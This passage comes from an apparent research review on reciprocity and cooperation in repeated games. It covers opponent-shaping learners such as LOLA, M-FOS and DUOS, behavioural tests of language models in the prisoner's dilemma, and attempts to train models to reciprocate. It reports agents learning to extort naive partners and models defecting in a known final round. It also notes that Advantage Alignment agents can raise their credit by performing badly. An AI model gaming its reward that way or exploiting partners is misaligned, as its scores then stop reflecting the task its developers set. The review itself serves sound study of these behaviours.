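The naive learner becomes less cooperative in both cases. The added term makes the agent respond more strongly to its partner's actions, because a more responsive agent gives its partner a reason to cooperate. Once η is above one quarter, the agent becomes more likely to return cooperation and less likely to forgive defection.

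Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind, letting the policies depend on both players' previous moves. They ran one version with exact calculations and one that estimated the formula from sampled games:

| Learners | Tit-for-tat score | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Two naive learners, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
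| Two LOLA learners, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The tit-for-tat score seems to measure how closely the policies resemble tit-for-tat, on a scale where constant defectors already get about 20%. It can't be the share of pairs that played tit-for-tat, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had done so, their average reward would have been about −1.8. Even so, the LOLA agents clearly learned more than just to cooperate. After one player defected alone, the defector usually cooperated in the next round while the other retaliated, as tit-for-tat prescribes.

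Selfish designers would also have a reason to use LOLA. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 to its partner's −1.54, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. A more advanced learner, which assumes its partner is using LOLA, earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned against the same partner.

### What the agent has to know about its partner

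To calculate the added term, a LOLA agent needs its partner's payoffs and the exact numbers that define its partner's policy. It also assumes that its partner learns naively, with a step of known size. A developer might know all this in a simulation, but not about a competitor's agent.

Foerster and colleagues tried to relax one of these requirements by having the agent infer its partner's policy from the partner's moves. In the game Coins, naive learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately, while LOLA agents with full access to the partner's policy took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA agents that had to infer the policy did so about 60% of the time.

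Those percentages make the loss look smaller than it was. Taking one's own coin raises the joint score by 1 point and taking the partner's lowers it by 1, so collecting coins at random gains the pair nothing on average. At 80%, the pair earns about 0.6 of a point per coin, and at 60% it earns only 0.2, a fifth of what full cooperation would give. The researchers reported only which coins the agents took and how many points they earned. The LOLA agents learned to cooperate in Coins, but these measurements don't establish that they would have retaliated against a partner that took their coins.

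When two LOLA agents train together, each also wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its partner without adapting in return. This may be why LOLA can move away from stable outcomes that ordinary learning would keep. The method in *COLA* looks for a pair of learning rules that correctly anticipate each other.

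Other successors to LOLA address different weaknesses. According to *LOQA* (2024), Stable Opponent Shaping mixes LOLA with a more stable method that has stronger guarantees of reaching a solution. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA finds tit-for-tat when the policy is a table with a separate entry for each situation, and proposes an alternative update, POLA. *LOQA*'s own method influences the partner through an estimate of the partner's Q-values, so it doesn't have to work through the partner's learning step.

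Some of these results are hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues obtained nearly the same rewards as the original LOLA experiment, but they matched *LOQA*'s published policy in only one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with its released code. A related method, Advantage Alignment, failed in all six runs.

M-FOS, another successor, doesn't assume any particular learning rule. It treats each new policy as an action and learns over many matches how these actions change its partner's behaviour. When trained against naive learners, M-FOS learned extortion instead of tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had expected neither this nor LOLA's discovery of tit-for-tat. An agent that can influence how its partner learns has no selfish reason to split the gains equally unless the partner can influence it too.

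### Populations that learn at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin found a way for naive learners to reach reciprocity without anticipating each other. They simulated 2,500 agents, each playing everyone else. Each agent adjusted only two numbers, its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and its chance of cooperating after its partner defected. An agent that cooperated gave up half as much payoff as its partner gained.

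The agents all ended up defecting when they learned at the same speed, but the population moved to generous tit-for-tat when their learning speeds varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39 around the same average.

Both populations first became almost completely unforgiving. The fast learners also stopped returning cooperation, but some slow learners that had started out highly reciprocal still mostly returned it when they stopped forgiving defection, which made them close to tit-for-tat. There were enough of them to make cooperation advantageous for the other slow learners, which began to reciprocate as well. Once most of the slow learners reciprocated, forgiving defection also became advantageous.

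Tit-for-tat is again an intermediate step toward a more generous strategy, as it was in Nowak and Sigmund's evolutionary model, although these agents never copy one another. The agents forgive about half of all defections, the highest safe level at these payoffs. Forgiving this often leaves partners with no incentive to cooperate, so small disturbances can upset the population. When Wolfe and Plotkin moved random groups of agents away from generous tit-for-tat, populations always recovered their reciprocity if the agents' speeds varied and never did if the speeds were equal.

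The finding doesn't tell a developer how to train two agents to cooperate. Populations of ten had mixed results, and cooperation also required a high enough ratio of benefit to cost. Adding random noise to the learning steps made large populations cooperate even at equal speeds, but two noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The agents also calculated their payoffs exactly, and their strategies could depend only on the partner's last move, which excludes win-stay, lose-shift.

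### From extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation from selfish learners by varying their partners instead of their learning speeds. Their agents were sequence models, which use the whole record of a game to choose the next move. Training changes such a network only between games, but the network can still adapt during a game, a process called in-context learning, because its choices depend on its partner's earlier moves.

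Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator scored −1. A fixed length could in theory lead players to defect in the last round, and therefore in every round before it, but the researchers considered 100 rounds enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

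The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents could tell which kind of partner they had only from its moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent treats its partners as part of the environment. They also introduced a method that trains a network to predict the game's moves and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action with the better predicted outcome. On average over ten runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under either method.

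In one comparison, agents trained only with other learners and ended up defecting. In another, they trained with the full mix of partners but knew in advance whom they were facing, and they again ended up defecting. To learn to cooperate, the agents therefore needed varied partners and had to discover during the game how each would respond.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart to find out why:

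1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever its partner rewarded, the new one could draw it into cooperating on unequal terms. In other words, the new agent learned extortion.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next.

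The last step seems to conflict with Press and Dyson's result that two extortioners end up defecting against each other, but those extortioners have fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues' agents demand more than their share but also adapt when their partner makes cooperation worthwhile. Each can therefore change the other's behavior, and neither can maintain a one-sided advantage.

In the full experiment, these effects occur together. Playing with random partners keeps the agents adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by other learners, and the pressure they put on each other leads them to cooperate. This also explains why telling agents in advance who their partners are harms cooperation. An agent that already knows it faces another learner doesn't have to adapt during the game, so its partner can't influence it.

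The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the new prediction method than for A2C. When Weis and colleagues started two A2C agents with extortion policies, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later collapsed into defection. When extorting a frozen partner, the agent using the prediction method earned about 0.9 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C agent earned about 1.25 with a more irregular strategy.

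The final agents cooperate conditionally, but they don't necessarily play tit-for-tat. Partway through training, they were already defecting heavily against fixed partners that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. Defecting is the selfish best reply to a partner that doesn't reciprocate. The agents were presumably also exploiting partners that always cooperate, whereas tit-for-tat would cooperate with them.

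Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could work for larger models, since language models already learn in context and train on varied behaviour, but they tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma. Random memory-one strategies are easy to generate in that game because it has two labelled moves. In a game like Coins, random movements would mostly produce partners who wander, so a designer would have to find another source of varied and responsive partners.

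### A learning rule found by search

The methods so far all use learning rules that people designed, whereas Lee and colleagues searched for one automatically. Their system, DUOS, uses an outer network to decide how the agent should change its policy after each 20-round match. The network receives a summary of the agent's own experience, including how often the partner cooperated after each outcome, and returns a change in the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. When in use, the network doesn't need access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

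The researchers trained the outer network to earn high rewards over a sequence of 100 matches. At first, 40% of its partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and opponents trained to exploit the network. When DUOS played a copy, they credited each player with the average of the two players' rewards. This gave the two players a shared goal, so their cooperation is weaker evidence that selfish learning can produce cooperation than the results from LOLA or from Weis and colleagues.

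DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma tournament in which the Reciprocator finished seventh. The next table gives each entrant's average against its eight partners and its result against a naive learner. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Entrant | Average reward | Against the naive learner | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA, inferring its partner's policy | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
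| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA, inferring its partner's policy | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| M-FOS, using only the history of play | 1.73 | 3.13 | 1.83 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.93 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | – |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 |

SHAPER and COALA-PG, like M-FOS, learn from long sequences of matches how to influence a partner that is still learning.

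DUOS exploits naive learners effectively but cooperates with copies of itself, which is far from tit-for-tat. By the end of their matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. The learner earned less than the 1 point per round it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Its cooperation depended on the way DUOS kept changing its policy. When Lee and colleagues made DUOS play its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and almost always by the end.

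The full results also show that different learners rarely cooperated. Full cooperation would have given each player 3 points, but both players averaged more than 2 in only three of the 36 pairings. LOLA, the entrant known for learning tit-for-tat, was in all three, paired with the naive learner, DUOS and the Reciprocator. This suggests that learning to reciprocate carries over to unfamiliar partners better than learning to exploit, although LOLA did poorly against several other shapers.

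DUOS can apply the rule it learned in the prisoner's dilemma to some other games. Without further training, copies of DUOS playing each other earned 2.92 points per round in Chicken, where full cooperation gives 3, and 3.79 in Stag Hunt, where full cooperation gives 4. Against other entrants, DUOS finished third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt.

In Coins, Lee and colleagues had to use a different rule that could only scale an ordinary learning step up to its normal size or reverse it. Training set the scale to about 1 in every situation, so the agent learned like any selfish learner. It finished third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS, neither of which won by cooperating. In nine of the ten pairings between different entrants, the two players' combined score was negative because they took each other's coins more often than their own. In the tenth, between DUOS and a naive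 learner, the combined score was barely above zero.

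## Behavioural tests of language models in repeated games

Unlike the agents in the previous section, which learned the prisoner's dilemma by playing it, language models start the game with tendencies from earlier training. Developers train them to predict text, including decades of writing about tit-for-tat, and then to be helpful assistants. To test a model, researchers describe the game in a prompt, list the moves so far and ask for the next one.

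### Responses to cooperation and defection

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The prompts explained the payoffs in words, labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, and announced the number of rounds. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played against one another, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, with five trials per combination. Nine larger models played only against the fixed strategies, with one trial each.

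The table shows how often some models cooperated after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected. The last two columns show what a partner would earn per round by always cooperating or always defecting in a long prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, calculated from those rates.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Steady cooperator would earn | Constant defector would earn |
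|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash play close to tit-for-tat, and a partner would earn more than twice as much by cooperating with them as by defecting. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. DeepSeek R1 is relatively forgiving but cooperates only half the time after its partner cooperates, so its partner would do better to defect. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation.

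All 25 models cooperated after a defection less than one third of the time, the highest safe rate for generous tit-for-tat. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played tit-for-tat but forgave each defection with a probability of 4.5%, one accidental defection would lead to about 21 more before cooperation returned. It would lead to two more at a forgiveness rate of one third, and to more than 300 at Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 0.3%.

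But the measured rates aren't forgiveness probabilities in this strict sense, because they pool ten games and all kinds of partners. Only four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and one of the others rewards players for doing the opposite of the majority. Some of the partners never stop defecting. In a ten-round game against a constant defector, nine of the model's moves come after a defection. A model that forgave the first defection a third of the time and never forgave the later ones would score under 4%, so a low rate doesn't rule out some forgiveness of a single defection. The larger models also played few games. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% represents eight acts of forgiveness in 179 rounds.

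Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger. A low cooperation rate after defections can't establish this, because strict tit-for-tat never cooperates after a defection either. The two strategies differ when the partner goes back to cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after only 77.5% of its partners' cooperative moves, which could reflect lingering punishment, but it also always defected in the last round. Excluding that round would raise the figure to about 87%, if partners cooperated as often just before it as they did earlier.

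### The last round

A player who knows which round is the last can defect in it without fear of retaliation. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 32%. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 56% to 57%. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 probably kept reciprocating as before. The 57% doesn't mean that it began defecting against the rest of its partners, since many of those had already been defecting. Reciprocating to the end leaves it open to exploitation for at most one round, whereas a partner that expects Gemini 3 Pro to defect in round 10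 has less reason to cooperate in round 9.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, compared games of exactly ten rounds with games of at least ten. The five models, mostly older ones, played each other and themselves. They all cooperated throughout when they didn't know which round was the last. When they did know, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

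### Developers and generations

Overall cooperation in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The four larger Claude models all cooperated around 70% of the time, within three percentage points of each other, while the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time. Part of this gap arose because the smaller models also played one another. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners had defected before half of its moves, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also returned cooperation less often, at 68.5%.

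Cooperation changed a great deal between generations, and not always in the same direction:

- **Google's Flash models** rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% with Gemini 3. Its larger models then fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **OpenAI's Mini models** fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 and 6.3% with GPT-5. Its larger models went from 53.7% with GPT-4.1 down to 23.0% with GPT-5.3 and back up to 48.4% with GPT-5.4.

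Affonso describes OpenAI's record as a 33-fold decline, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a different size class. Affonso also warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the paper's figures, defection would rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double but still a serious change for anyone who relied on the old model's behaviour.

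Older studies also found large differences between models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the well-known result that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because none of the studies here covers the most capable models available in December 2026, and behaviour has changed too much between generations to safely assume that those models behave like their predecessors.

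### Whole strategies

Most tests record only the moves that come up during play. Pal and colleagues instead asked each model for its choice in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per situation. They used the usual payoffs and labelled the options L and R. The table gives the cooperation rates.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
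|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

This method can distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, and GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly. Llama 3.3 70B was close to generous tit-for-tat, though more forgiving after joint defection, and its cooperation rates meet the test for a partner strategy. The other four models never forgave a lone defection. However, Pal and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic, so a model that is modestly inclined to forgive may never do so under them.

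Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, a strategy that differs from tit-for-tat only in cooperating after both players defect. Forgiver handles mistakes poorly. If one of two Forgiver players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first returns to cooperating, and they continue to take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. The next mistake, whether an accidental defection or an accidental cooperation, restores mutual cooperation, so when mistakes are rare they average 2.75 points per round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat. Two copies of GPT-5 would recover in about three rounds, because the player that defected by accident often defects again while the other retaliates, and both cooperate after a joint defection.

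Like win-stay, lose-shift, Forgiver is weak against constant defectors, who earn more against it than cooperators do in any game that might end. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to this strategy even when the prompt gave each round a 50% chance of being the last. With that chance, a constant defector would expect 7.3 points against Forgiver and a cooperator only 6. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative as the chance of ending rose, which is what they should do in theory.

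The results for Llama 3.3 70B give the clearest reason for caution about all these measurements. The model reciprocated generously in Pal and colleagues' study and did the reverse in Affonso's. The two studies used different games, showed different amounts of history and allowed different amounts of randomness in the answers, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Even within Pal and colleagues' study, the model switched to grim trigger when one added line stated the chance that the game would end.

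### Wording, units and language

Pal and colleagues also added one-sentence instructions to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection when told to maximise their own points, although the original prompt already said that their reward was their total points. When told to "be a saint", four of the five models cooperated unconditionally, which would leave them open to exploitation. Asking the models to think about fair outcomes gave results closer to Forgiver. Someone who deploys an agent to get a good deal could therefore remove its reciprocity with an ordinary instruction.

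Rescaling the payoffs can also affect how models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) multiplied every payoff by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way at every scale. Five models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, and were told there would be ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties.

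| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The largest changes came at small payoffs, and their direction varied by model. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. The design can't separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written, and decimals may be unfamiliar to the models in this setting.

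The prompts also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 did so at every scale. The story may partly explain this, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. A designer can't assume that telling a model to be cooperative will make it cooperate with its partner.

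Sensitivity to scale also varied with the language of the prompt, typically by a factor of about two within a model. This is weak evidence that language itself caused the difference, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward.

The study's results on reciprocity are less encouraging than Affonso's. In all five models, a player's next move was more strongly related to its own last move than to its partner's. Some of this tendency to repeat moves may come from pooling players told to be cooperative with those told to be selfish, since both may stick to one move whatever their partners do. But Qwen3 was less likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated, and the games rarely looked like textbook reciprocity. Of those that Han and colleagues labelled as tit-for-tat, 95% didn't fit it exactly, so the label meant only that tit-for-tat was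 the closest of four standard strategies.

A reciprocity score from a single prompt depends on the prompt as much as on the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking for this kind of fragility by varying the persona, the instructions and the format of the history while keeping the payoffs fixed.

### Comparisons with people

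A player who cooperates because of reciprocity should cooperate less when partners keep changing, since a new partner can't return an earlier favour. In the human data used by Gao and Raffo (2026) in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Gao and Raffo ran similar 100-round games with five small open models, calling the moves blue and yellow.

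None of the models responded as people did. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, while Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt for changing partners also left out the history with a particular opponent, and the prompts described the models as human. Still, high cooperation here seems to be default behaviour. Qwen's results also don't show whether it would retaliate, because its partner never defected.

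GPT-5.2's games with people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment provide better evidence because the people sometimes defected. Tit-for-tat's estimated share of the model's play ranged from 47% to 90% across the three treatments. Grim trigger accounted for another 43% when the players chatted once before each game. The researchers attribute these differences to the situations the model faced, not to a change in the model. GPT-5.2 punished defections for longer than people did, which may reduce payoffs with partners who defect once to test it.

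Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, reported that models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies and adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy. The evidence is poor. They counted wins, which reward defection in this game, and their prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. They recruited only ten people for comparison, and the paper contradicts itself on whether people or models adapt faster. It is also unclear how models that cooperated in 81% of rounds could average the 4.25 points the paper lists, since the usual payoffs would allow at most 3.4.

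### Reciting a strategy or working it out

Tit-for-tat is discussed in models' training data, so a good score might come from recognising a famous game. Neutral labels make recognition harder, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may be enough to identify the game. Recognition alone doesn't explain the results, because a model that recognised the game and applied the standard advice should not change its play when every payoff doubles.

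Pal and colleagues also asked models for strategies that base each move on the previous two rounds, a problem with much less published work to draw on. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still gave strategies that sustain cooperation and are equilibria, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B did not. At least some models can therefore go a little beyond the best-known strategies, though they could be extending familiar advice.

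*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines how a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, chooses its moves. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, each against one of five fixed strategies. The researchers never named the game or the opponent's strategy to the model. After each sentence of reasoning, they measured which strategy the model attributed to its opponent and which move it favoured.

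The model mostly tried to identify its opponent's strategy and then respond to it. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Defection is the best selfish reply to such an opponent, but tit-for-tat would never defect against one. The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did, which suggests that it used the belief to decide.

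This approach often failed against tit-for-tat. In almost half of the rounds, the model misidentified its opponent's strategy in its final answer. In 95% of those cases, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. As joint defections built up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection and kept defecting, which made its opponent keep defecting too. Part of the problem was that the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. After ten joint defections in a row, the two strategies look the same, and the model can tell them apart only by cooperating once and seeing whether its opponent cooperates in the next round. A model that simply played tit-for-tat by rote would have avoided the repeated defections here by cooperating from the start.

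### From labelled moves to real tasks

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't reliably predict behaviour in other simple games. Affonso found that cooperative models demanded about as much as uncooperative ones when bargaining over a fixed sum. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 20% of the time but scored 0.59 for trust in games about entrusting money to another player, above the average for Anthropic's far more cooperative models.

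Tests in which a model plays a copy of itself are an especially poor guide to how it will treat strangers. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven frontier models and found that their apparent favouritism towards copies comes from expecting the copy to choose the same way. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were as closely linked to their own. Most partners outside a laboratory have no such link to the model. The researchers conclude that current behavioural tests give limited guidance about deployment risks.

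Real tasks also rarely give a model two labelled moves and a complete record of the other side's moves. An agent negotiating a delivery contract has to decide whether a late reply is a defection, a mistake or neither, and its instructions will usually tell it to serve its client. The studies here measure how models act when the moves are already labelled as cooperation or defection, and Pal and colleagues' results suggest that instructions to serve a client could easily change how they act.

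## Training language models to reciprocate

Adding a sentence to the prompt can stop a language model from reciprocating, so some researchers have tried to train models to reciprocate. As with smaller agents, they can either reward reciprocity directly or change how the model learns from its own score.

### A penalty for betrayal

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, directly on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They set T = 4 and used the usual 3, 1 and 0 for the other payoffs. The prompt included the payoff table and both players' moves from the previous round, with the moves labelled action1 and action2. In the main experiments, the partner played tit-for-tat.

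The study compared four rewards: the model's own points, both players' points added together, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and the model's own points combined with that penalty. With these payoffs, defecting instead of cooperating always earns a player 1 more point in that round and lowers the joint total by 2. The table shows how much each reward changes when the model defects in a single round instead of cooperating.

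| Reward | Gain from defecting after the partner cooperated | Gain from defecting after the partner defected | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | +1 | +1 | To defect |
| Both players' points | −2 | −2 | To cooperate |
| Penalty only | −3 | 0 | Almost never to defect after cooperation, and to cooperate in general |
| Own points and penalty | −2 | +1 | To avoid defecting after cooperation, while cooperating about half the time overall |

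The results follow these one-round incentives closely. This is odd in the first row, because cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat here once w reaches 1/3, and much simpler Q-learners have found it. The training software may be the reason. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) mentions that the default version of the same library treats each answer as a separate episode with an immediate reward. A model trained that way can't learn that defecting now will lower its score in the next round.

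### Half of tit-for-tat

The penalty applies only when the model defects against a partner who has just cooperated. After the partner defects, the model gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has no incentive to retaliate. Tit-for-tat avoids the penalty, but so does unconditional cooperation. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can incur it, because both sometimes defect right after the partner has cooperated. Affonso measured how often untrained models cooperate after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects, and the penalty targets only the first of these rates.

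Whether a partner can exploit the model depends on the forgiveness rate the penalty allows. If the model forgives each defection with probability q, a constant defector averages 1 + 3q points per round, which is more than the 3 points for joint cooperation when q is above 2/3.

When Tennant and colleagues later tested the penalty-trained models against a random partner, the models mostly defected after the partner defected, much as tit-for-tat would. But their reward did not encourage retaliation, so a different model, or the same model trained again, could obey the rule equally well and still be easy to exploit.

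Adding the model's own points makes defection worth 1 point after the partner defects, so the one-round incentives exactly match tit-for-tat. The model's 50% cooperation rate is also consistent with tit-for-tat. Each training episode began with a random pair of previous moves, and two tit-for-tat players who start that way cooperate half the time on average.

A designer can also train a model on example answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this for a version of the game in which one player sees the other's choice before moving. The researchers calculated the best choices for a purely selfish agent and for a morally motivated one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce them. The designer must therefore decide in advance how the model should respond to a defection.

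### Carrying the rule into other games

Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other two-choice games, using the new labels action3 and action4. Models trained with the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator in these games. Models trained on both players' points cooperated in all of them, even one where joint defection gave each player 4 points and joint cooperation only 1. They had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise total points. The rule against betrayal also does harm in that game, because two players who start by cooperating and obey it never reach the better outcome.

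Further tests suggest that the models partly learned which labels and positions to choose. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the selfishly trained model kept choosing action2 and so appeared highly moral, while the morally trained models appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In the main transfer tests, cooperation always had the lower-numbered label and the first row, so a model could have carried over part of its behaviour without understanding the new game.

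The models behaved much the same when the prompt described the payoffs in a sentence instead of a table. Their choices moved closer to random when the prompt gave no payoffs, as in one that offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. Even then, the models trained with the penalty or on joint points still leaned towards cooperation. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned a general moral principle, and the label tests support that objection.

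### Training on the partner's response

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, changed the learning method instead of adding a moral rule. They first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model played copies of itself and learned from its own score. They used three games:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the usual payoffs and moves labelled A and B.
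- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each player knows how much the other values every item. If they claim more than there is, they share it in proportion to their claims.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which they divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other.

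In the last two games, cooperating means letting whichever player values the items more take them. Every model came to play greedily in all three games, even models that started out fairly cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which, like LOLA, is an opponent-shaping method. A player's *advantage* in a round measures how much better it does from that round on than it did in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

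credit = own advantage now + βγ × (partner's advantage now) × (own past advantages)

The sum of past advantages gives older rounds less weight, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. In the prisoner's dilemma, β was 0.5 and γ was 0.9. Suppose the agent's advantage was −2 in the previous round, and its latest move gives the partner an advantage of −3. Ignoring earlier rounds and reward scaling, the added credit is 0.45 × (−3) × (0.9 × −2), or +2.43. If the agent's previous advantage had been +2, the added credit for the same move would be −2.43. The agent therefore learns to hurt partners after doing badly and help them after doing well, which is much like the effect of the Reciprocator's product of balance and influence.

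The models turn greedy if β is too low, but if it is too high, they can increase the added term by performing badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

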